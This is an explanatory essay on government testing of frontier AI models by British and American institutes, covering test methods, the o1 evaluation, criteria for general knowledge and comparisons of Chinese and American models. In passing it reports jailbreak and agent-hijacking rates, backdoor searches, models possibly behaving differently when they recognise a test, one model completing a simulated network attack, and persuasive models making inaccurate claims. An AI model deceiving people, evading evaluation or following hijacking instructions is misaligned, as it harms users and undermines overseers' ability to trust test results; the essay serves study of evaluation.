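# Do government-commissioned AI model evaluations build general knowledge about risk?

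## Who commissions tests of AI models and how a test runs

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The companies that build large models routinely run such tests on their own products. Since 2023 governments have run them too, mostly on frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose systems) and often to check for security risks, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network by itself. A commissioned evaluation is one that a government runs, or hires somebody to run, to answer a question of its own. It is called a pre-deployment test if it happens before the developer releases the model to the public.

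### The British and American institutes

Most of what the public knows about this work comes from two bodies. One is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, or UK AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has been building a testing team since November 2023, at first as the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name on 14 February 2025. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, describes its methods at some length and remains a good guide to how such testing is done. In that post, the institute declined to treat its tests as certificates because it thought the science was too young for anyone to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

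Its American counterpart has had three names in three years. A 2023 executive order under President Biden created it as the US AI Safety Institute (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Under President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), federal agencies must now write "superintelligence" where they used to write AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the centre has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of its published evaluations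 carry the name CAISI, which is still the most convenient name to use.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with an emphasis on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and searches them for backdoors, hidden behaviours that somebody could trigger later. Much of what CAISI has made public comes from this second job. NIST lists assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A tester can examine such a model without an agreement with the developer and without learning any of the developer's secrets. This is probably a large part of why outsiders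 can read the results.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. According to the same story, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. That last point needs some qualification, since the centre's listing has an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026, and the centre is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to experiments with human participants. But members of Congress had been asking since August what had happened to its public reports on how safely particular systems perform.

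In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second, classified testing track alongside CAISI's. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a secret benchmark of cyber skill, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross its threshold. Developers who take part then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before their first trusted outside partners receive it. The legal bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security are in charge and that NIST has only a consulting role. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it a month later.

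### Partners, hired evaluators and the legal footing

AISI and CAISI both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government evaluation bodies. It first met in San Francisco in 2024 and took its current name in December 2025. The Network works mainly on evaluation methods. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of the institute's posts, records a joint exercise in July 2025 on testing AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks, and a meeting in Seoul a year later on best practice and open questions in measurement.

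Governments also buy or borrow outside expertise. AISI worked with the company Irregular on how much computing effort a fair cyber test needs, and it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of their own work and how to test for it. In November 2024 it offered bounties to anyone who could devise new evaluations. CAISI has a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers in the United States until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. An audit is not a commissioned evaluation in the sense used above if the developer hires the auditor, even when a government demands the audit.

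Almost all of this testing rests on voluntary agreements. The first American ones date from 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements continue on updated terms. Britain's AISI also describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Testing that depends on companies' goodwill is fragile, and British access was in dispute as recently as September 2026.

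Three bills before the US Congress would replace voluntary cooperation with legal requirements. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies are already under pressure to comply with a process that is formally voluntary. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on testing and would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas MONITOR and Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

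### The main types of test

The cheapest type of test is the question set. A tester asks the model hundreds of questions, on laboratory technique for instance, and a second language model usually marks the answers against an expert-written rubric. Agent tasks give the model tools and let it act over many steps. AISI often uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a "flag" in a target computer system, because software can score success automatically. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated computer network, in which the model attempts an attack from beginning to end. In early 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges of its own.

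The other two types need people. In expert red-teaming, specialists either work through the known steps of a crime with the model or start from an open goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. An uplift study is an experiment that compares what people achieve with an AI model's help to what they achieve with only ordinary tools, such as internet search.

Realistic tests take time, and developers have little of it before a launch, so UK AISI planned its testing in tiers. The first tier consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If these show a worrying increase in capability over earlier models, testers spend another week or two on manual work and tailored prompting. Full red-teaming and uplift studies, which can take several weeks, follow only after a significant increase or worrying results in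 the second tier. The scheme assumes that the quick tests give warning of what the slower ones would find, and AISI acknowledged that nobody knew how far this holds. If the automated tests missed a dangerous skill, the more thorough tests would never be run. AISI also cautioned against drawing strong claims from automated results alone, and noted that red-teamers usually try each scenario only once.

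### One test in order: OpenAI's o1

The joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 is old for this field, but its written record shows the steps of a test unusually well. o1 was among the first models to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI wrote that this ability might become the basis for dangerous applications.

The tests followed agreements made in 2024. The two governments' institutes agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them, and OpenAI signed its memorandum with the American institute that year.

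The developer then gives the testers a snapshot, a copy of the model as it stands on a given day. OpenAI wrote in its *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, that the institutes had examined "a version of the o1 model". Developers can keep changing a model before and after launch, so a result strictly applies only to the copy tested. Testers have since gained more access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers now frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do instead of how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

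Next, the testers choose tasks. The tests of o1 covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. AISI says it begins with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, and builds tasks that match the steps. If the concern is misuse by a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and AISI suggests copying them from recordings of real beginners. Some steps are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a harmless proxy and then have to show that it is a fair substitute.

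Testers then try to get the model to show its best performance, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, sometimes train the model further on similar tasks, and try to break through its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it. The full report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), includes a section on agent design for this reason. Too little effort at elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Tuning the methods on the same tasks that are later scored can make it look stronger, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Even so, AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before its results came near what a motivated attacker could get out of a model.

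Each run follows a protocol that sets the prompts, tools, limits, number of attempts and scoring. One of the limits is the token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and produce while it attempts a task. AISI and Irregular found in 2026 that recent models succeed at more cyber tasks when the budget is larger, so a low cap can hide a real ability. Testers also give the same tasks to people or to other models, because a score means little without a comparison. The o1 report, for example, lists its comparison models.

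Scoring is simple when an answer is clearly right or wrong. For open-ended answers, a language model applies the experts' rubric. Human experts also grade some of these answers so that testers can calibrate the model's grades against theirs.

Finally, the testers report their findings to the company, which can repair the safeguards that failed, and to officials, who learn what the model can do. The public sees the findings last, if at all. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card that mentioned the tests by two governments but left out the results. The public could use the model for thirteen days before AISI announced the published findings on 18 December. They appeared in a full report and in a shorter overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

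### How much testing there is, and what it might teach

UK AISI had tested more than 30 AI systems by late 2025. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. The two figures can't be added together, because one counts systems and the other counts evaluations, and the institutes ran some tests jointly. UK AISI's list for 2026 includes work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and (jointly with CAISI) the Chinese model Kimi K3.

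The public record covers far less than those totals. Up to the end of 2025, the titles and summaries in the same list identify five tested models by name, o1 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. Other results reached the public without the model's name or combined with results for other models. Confidentiality terms account for part of the gap.

AISI has always intended its tests to serve others besides officials. In 2024 it said the benefits of independent testing included advancing the science of evaluation, checking companies' claims and preparing governments. But in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from early 2026, CAISI wrote that consistent practices to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

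Suppose a model fails to complete an attack on a cyber range, and officials conclude that they need not object to its release. Six months later a different company brings another model, and perhaps a different team tests it on a new range with a token budget ten times as large. This model succeeds. It may be more dangerous than the first, or its test may only have been easier. The first decision did not require anyone to make sure that a later reader could tell which. A test made for one decision about one model may or may not provide useful information about the next model.

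## How to judge whether a test has added general knowledge

An official deciding whether to object to a model's release needs evidence about that model quickly. Understanding AI risk more broadly requires claims that apply beyond a single model, such as "models of this kind can do X under conditions Y". One test can serve both purposes, but a test that is good enough for the official may be of little use to anyone else.

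In 1969, the educational researchers Lee Cronbach and Patrick Suppes distinguished "decision-oriented" from "conclusion-oriented" studies. In a decision-oriented study, the investigator supplies information to answer a question posed by a decision-maker, such as a school administrator. In a conclusion-oriented study, the investigator picks the question, usually a general one, and treats each finding as a means to understanding. *The Wisdom of Scientific Inquiry on Education* (Glass, 2024), written in 1970, quotes their remark that the decision-oriented study "is a commissioned study". Glass argued that evaluation borrows its methods from the sciences and "contributes little in return", because an evaluator can find out how well something works without finding out why. Even when the evaluator does learn why, the explanation may interest nobody else, as with Glass's electric razor, which worked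 poorly because he had dropped it on the bathroom floor.

A release decision also involves judgements that can't be made by testing alone. Making Science Public's *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science* (2014), a blog post on science for governments, quotes Ed Levy on an American advisory committee for skin and eye drugs, whose members vote on whether a drug is safe and effective. No single discipline can fully answer that question, though toxicologists can test parts of it. Whether an AI model may be released is a similar question, because the answer depends partly on the company's safeguards, what rival models can already do, and how much risk ministers will accept. Officials may therefore use a test to make a good decision even if outsiders learn nothing from it.

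### Five criteria

Test results add to general knowledge if later investigators can build on them. To do that, they need to be able to find a result, interpret it, compare it with other results, apply it beyond the original case, and check and correct it.

A test result adds to general knowledge only if people can find it, and many results fail this requirement. The 2024 report on o1 passes because anyone can read it. Some of CAISI's evaluations fail because the public knows of them only as part of a running total. Secret results may still accumulate inside government if the next team has clearance and knows where to look. Britain's record is better than most. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits AISI's published reports, its open-source testing software Inspect and its Frontier AI Trends Report with more transparency than any voluntary regime offers.

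To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what it estimates and how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is how well the model does on those 100 questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do across a much larger set of similar questions. The best estimate may be 80% for both, but generalized accuracy is less certain because the estimate also depends on which 100 questions the tester picked. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. Here that is about four percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about eight points either way. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.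 A report that gives only "80%" fails this criterion. NIST's analysis of 22 models on three sets of questions passes, because it estimates each quantity separately and gives its uncertainty.

Readers also have to know whether a score reflects the ability that the testers claim to measure, a property methodologists call construct validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has a useful checklist, which includes whether an evaluation misses important parts of the ability, whether something else could have influenced the score, and whether the model might have behaved differently because it recognised a test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question-writers assigned and how hard the questions were for models, so a report that a model "answers expert-level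 questions" may be less informative than it seems.

Test results can be compared only if the tests have something in common. A programme that NIST announced in July 2026 easily meets this condition. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it applies the same data, metrics and scoring to every model, and it keeps the datasets from developers so that the questions don't leak into training. Results from two cyber tests run on different cyber ranges with different token budgets would not be comparable, and adjusting the scores afterwards can't fully correct for those differences.

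One criterion is whether the result holds beyond the original case. AISI and Irregular's finding about token budgets meets it, because the finding covers several models and testers can use it to plan tests of the next one. A single uplift study does not meet it if officials read the study as a verdict on AI in general. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from one model version, one narrow task and participants who are used to AI may not carry over to other models, tasks or people. It recommends treating a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration", and notes that the policy stakes make it tempting to claim more.

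Checking and correcting is the hardest criterion to meet in secret. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes a commissioned food safety review that meets it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired a scientific federation to assess sulfites, which stop food from discolouring and had caused severe allergic reactions and some deaths. The federation's expert panel drafted a report recommending warning labels, then took evidence from consumer groups, the food industry and researchers at a public meeting. Afterwards the panel changed its mind and recommended banning sulfites on some foods, including fresh produce on salad bars. The classified cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 does not meet the criterion, because only people with clearance can find out if one of its tasks is faulty or its threshold is in the wrong place.

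Meeting one of these criteria can make another harder to meet. If NIST published its hidden datasets, outsiders could check every question, but developers could train models on them, which would make later scores less informative.

### Cronbach's scheme for generalising

Cronbach spent much of his later career studying how to draw wider conclusions from one evaluation. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, give a tidied version of his scheme and acknowledge that his own definitions varied. Every study has units (whoever or whatever receives the treatment), treatments, observations of what happened, and settings. Lowercase utos stands for the instances on which the investigator collected data. Uppercase UTOS is the domain the question was about. *UTOS covers units, treatments, observations and settings that nobody in the study observed directly.

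The scheme fits model testing well. Take a test on a cyber range with no defenders:

| Element | In the test (utos) | In the official's question (UTOS) | Beyond both (*UTOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | The copy of the model that testers received | The version that the company releases | Next year's models, and other companies' |
| Treatments | These prompts, tools and token budget | Whatever a determined attacker would try | Techniques that nobody has invented yet |
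| Observations | Success or failure on these tasks, under this scoring | Ability to attack company networks | Other abilities, such as fraud |
| Settings | A simulated network without defenders | Real companies with security staff | Power stations, hospitals |

A release decision requires a step from the first column of examples to the second, and general knowledge about risk usually requires a further step to the third. The terms translate differently in an uplift study, where people are the units and access to the model is the treatment. Updating the model therefore changes the treatment in an uplift study but the unit in a capability test.

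In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) distinguish generalizability, which is inference from a sample to the population it came from, and transportability, which is inference to a different population. Using results on 100 cyber tasks to draw conclusions about all similar tasks is generalization, and good sampling helps. Applying results from today's models to next year's is transport. Nobody can sample next year's models, so the tester needs some other reason to think the result will carry over.

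Often the most useful reason to expect a result to hold elsewhere is knowledge of how it came about. Findley and colleagues add mechanisms and time to Cronbach's four elements, and Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, likewise treat causal mechanisms as central to what can hold across places and times. Suppose a model breaks into the simulated network by using a software flaw described in its training data. The result is little evidence about networks whose owners have fixed that flaw. If the model found a new flaw by studying the code, the result should apply much more widely. The score would be the same in both cases, so the testers have to look at what the model did. Cronbach also warned in 1975 that generalisations about people decay over time, and generalisations about AI models probably decay faster.

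Few researchers are careful about this. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals. About 65% mentioned external validity, but very few had a section devoted to it. They advise researchers to state the scope of a claim on every dimension, which a test report could do in a paragraph.

Capability tests support general conclusions more easily when a model succeeds than when it fails. A single success can refute the claim that no current model can carry out a certain attack, however unrepresentative the model or the network. A failure shows only that this model did not succeed with these tools, this budget and these testers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* states that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Shadish and colleagues, discussing Karl Popper's black swan example, note that falsification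 works only if the measure is valid. If a model succeeds only because the testers accidentally left a password accessible, the result does not refute the claim. Still, alarming results should accumulate more readily than reassuring ones, even though governments mostly commission tests in the hope of reassurance.

### Whether commissioned work can be science

Liora Salter's 1988 book examined what she called mandated science, meaning science produced or interpreted for public policy. According to Making Science Public, one scientist she interviewed called it "not science, but 'screening'".

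In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, contrasted "regulatory science", which serves government decisions, with university research. University researchers look for original and significant truths, publish papers, answer to their peers and set their own pace. Regulatory scientists look for truths relevant to policy and often leave their studies unpublished. They work to statutory timetables under political pressure, and answer to legislatures, courts and the media. When evidence is weak, regulators often can't wait for more data as university researchers can. Jasanoff gave the example of the sweetener aspartame. A board of three scientists wanted further tests on whether it caused brain tumours, but the FDA approved certain uses without waiting for those tests.

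Jasanoff does not think regulatory science is bad science. She thinks research science also rests on negotiation among experts, though they usually have settled methods and lower stakes. She calls her two categories "ideal types" and says real work seldom fits neatly into either. In an interview that Making Science Public quotes, she described the aim of regulatory science as "serviceable truth", or science "good enough for decisions".

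If she is right, model testers will plan around launch dates, stop once officials know enough to decide, and leave much of their work unpublished. Companies will challenge results that could cost them money. But in her contrast, regulatory science also has an advantage, because investigators have to follow approved protocols and agency guidelines, which should make their results easier to compare. Model testing already has the deadlines but so far has few agreed protocols, so it gets little of this advantage.

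Donald Stokes was more hopeful. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he disputed the view of Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report shaped postwar American science policy, that basic research is done without thought of practical ends and that applied work drives out pure research when the two are mixed. Stokes replied that whether researchers seek understanding and whether they seek practical use are separate questions, so they can seek both. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom and had no immediate use in mind, Thomas Edison wanted commercial lighting and had no interest in theory, and Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and practical use. In a lecture, *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes says that every study of Pasteur's later career had a practical purpose, and that Pasteur founded a new branch of science in the process.

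Another of Stokes's examples is closer to AI. Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric. Scientists had never seen such surfaces until engineers manufactured them. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and his work also led to valuable patents. Similarly, nobody could study language models until companies built them, and government testers see some of them before university researchers do, sometimes with the safeguards removed. On Stokes's view, this puts the testers in a very good position to discover something general.

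Edward Suchman had made a similar case for evaluation in 1967. He thought evaluators who set out to test a theoretical proposition contribute most in the long run, even to the programme they are evaluating. Glass was unconvinced, because success or failure in the field is weak evidence about a theory. A shaman with a false theory of illness may still cure people, and a prototype car may fail even when the physics behind it is correct.

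Stokes's argument has a gap when applied to commissioned testing. He shows that people who care about use can produce basic understanding, but the scientists he praises largely followed their own curiosity. Langmuir worked for a company, but no manager had to ask him for a theory of surfaces. An evaluator whose client sets the question and the deadline is more like Edison, who noticed an odd effect in a heated filament, wrote it in his notebook and went back to work. Stokes cites the historian Nathan Rosenberg's view that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had followed it up. A tester who sees a model do something strange the day before a report is due is in much the same position. But Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, points out that Stokes never ranked Pasteur's kind of work above the others, and that he expected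 purely applied work to feed basic research later. For model testing, this depends on someone recording the unexpected results and letting others read them.

The institutes set out to do both jobs. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists research to advance the "science of AI safety" as one of their core functions. In May 2026 CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Some of their output supports Stokes, including the work on token budgets and NIST's statistical methods, because it came from testing bodies and applies to models in general. But the results of individual tests look much more like Jasanoff's regulatory science. A research mandate can also change quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential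 Opacity* reports that AISI's remit shifted twice in 15 months, towards national security.

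## Choosing what to test

Whoever commissions a test largely determines what people can learn from it by choosing the question. Officials have asked testers whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, how a foreign rival's model compares with their own country's, and, less often, what makes models dangerous in general. Each question requires different models, tasks and comparisons.

### A release test with a deadline

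A release test may check only whether a model crosses a line. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary, the classified cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 determines when a system becomes a "covered frontier model". A yes or no is enough for an official to act on but much less useful to an analyst. If the line were five attacks out of ten, for example, a model that completed six would get the same label as one that completed all ten, and a collection of such labels would not show how fast the ability was growing. The test of o1 was also a release test, but it covered three fields and included comparison models, so readers learned roughly how capable o1 was relative to them.

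Tight deadlines further limit what testers can investigate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translated account of the think tank's report. UK AISI allowed up to two weeks for its automated tests alone. With 72 hours, testers could run whatever tests they had ready but would have little time to find out why a model scored as it did.

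### Comparing a rival's models

Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier Chinese models and publish the results. The centre must also assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, so its evaluations concern countries as much as models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first of these evaluations, published on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), some of which were private.

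The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Another American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average for similar performance. In the security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

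CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Ratios like this should be reported with the underlying rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. At these rates, an English-speaking user would rarely have noticed the difference.

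In November 2025 CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the results a month later. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model to date but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Readers can check that judgement against the published scores. The two models tied at 40% on one cyber benchmark, but Kimi K2 led by 14 points on the other, and it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics sets. In the censorship test, Kimi K2 agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These results are harder to build on because CAISI had enlarged the question set since September and warned readers not to compare the new scores with the earlier ones.

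The choice of tasks mattered most with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) assessed in April 2026. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models that were two months old. CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, about eight months old. Six of CAISI's nine benchmarks show how both could happen:

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
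| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

Every model scores near the top on the first two rows, so a developer who reports mostly such tests can truthfully show a tie. A gap appears on the private tests, perhaps partly because developers couldn't train on them, but it is just as wide on the hacking challenges, which are public and hard.

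CAISI combined the scores with a statistical method from exam marking, which treats models as students and estimates each one's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gave five fields equal weight, so school mathematics counted for as much as cyberattack. That weighting makes more sense for measuring national competitiveness than for measuring danger. In July 2026 CAISI also estimated cyber ability separately. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that Chinese model matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

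These comparisons are also useful because readers may have to rely on them for a government's test results on American models. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays. Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of 26 June, arguing that open findings benefit future researchers (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). The assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was dated 8 July and still included scores for American models, which CAISI had tested with some of their safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

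### One set of results, two questions

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American testers published a preliminary joint assessment on 23 July. They tested only cyber capabilities, and the way Moonshot hosted the model meant they could run only some of their tests. They therefore based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) acknowledge that this makes the estimate less certain than those for other models.

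Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had reported 21% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month, and the institutes did not explain the difference. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With initial access to the network and a budget of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

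The institutes begin their summary of findings by saying that Kimi K3 is "significantly below" the best models. They mention the completed attack only further down, where they conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access. The averages matter most to a government worried about falling behind, but the completed attack probably matters more to a hospital with an old network, because Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reports, and anyone can now run the model on their own machines.

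Even the second conclusion needs care. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and the test range had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the target. But the result is about what a model can do, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with American models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) similarly complained that Washington and Beijing were arguing that week over whose models the world should use, when the more important news was what a model had done.

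### Is the framing fair?

CAISI's harshest critic on this point is Hartford, whose *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the September 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He has an interest in the matter because he makes uncensored models and wants openly released weights to flourish. His evidence includes the press release, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates.

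Some of Hartford's objections have good answers. He complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, which also tend to have weaker safeguards, but one of the four American models in the comparison, gpt-oss, has open weights. He objected to private benchmarks because nobody can reproduce them, but the DeepSeek V4 results suggest why a tester would want some anyway. He also accused the government of blurring two risks, because a company that sends data to DeepSeek's servers in China is exposed in a way it would not be if it ran the weights itself. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, it ran the weights on its own servers and warned that the developer's online service might behave differently.

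CAISI also doesn't seem to have picked only the results that suited its client. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4's results, and reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2.

Hartford's best objection is that CAISI tested models for Chinese government narratives but not for American ones. Someone who wanted to know how governments shape the models built under them would need both tests, and the commission provided for only one, though a customer choosing between two products may not mind. He also noted that the report contained no evidence of backdoors in DeepSeek's weights. That is true, but it is weak evidence that there are none, because comparing benchmark scores is a poor way to find a backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in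 November that Chinese models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. None of the benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report tests for hidden triggers.

### An open research question

UK AISI's work on political persuasion began with a general question. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the institute says it wanted to understand what makes conversational AI persuasive and under what conditions. It worked with four universities, recruited more than 76,000 people in Britain, and published in *Science* (on 4 December 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute).

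Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements about one of 707 British political issues. They then talked for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for a set position on that issue, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

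The team used 19 models and varied one thing at a time where it could. To isolate the effect of size, it gave the same chat training to open models of very different sizes. Among these, ten times more computing power in the original training added about 1.8 percentage points of persuasion. To study training for persuasion, the team built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 replies would shift the listener most, and used that reply. This added 2.3 points to open models that had started at 7.3. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

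Researchers also randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in its persuasiveness. Many of those claims were wrong. When the team told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts and evidence, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

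Hackenburg and colleagues would have learned much less from testing a single model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the researchers treated the two as equal in size. An official who had tested only the first would have had an outdated number within eight months and no explanation for the change. By comparing many models, the researchers could attribute the increase to OpenAI's later training and conclude that such training matters more than size at the frontier. In Cronbach's terms, they varied the units and the treatments, which gives readers some basis for guessing about untested models.

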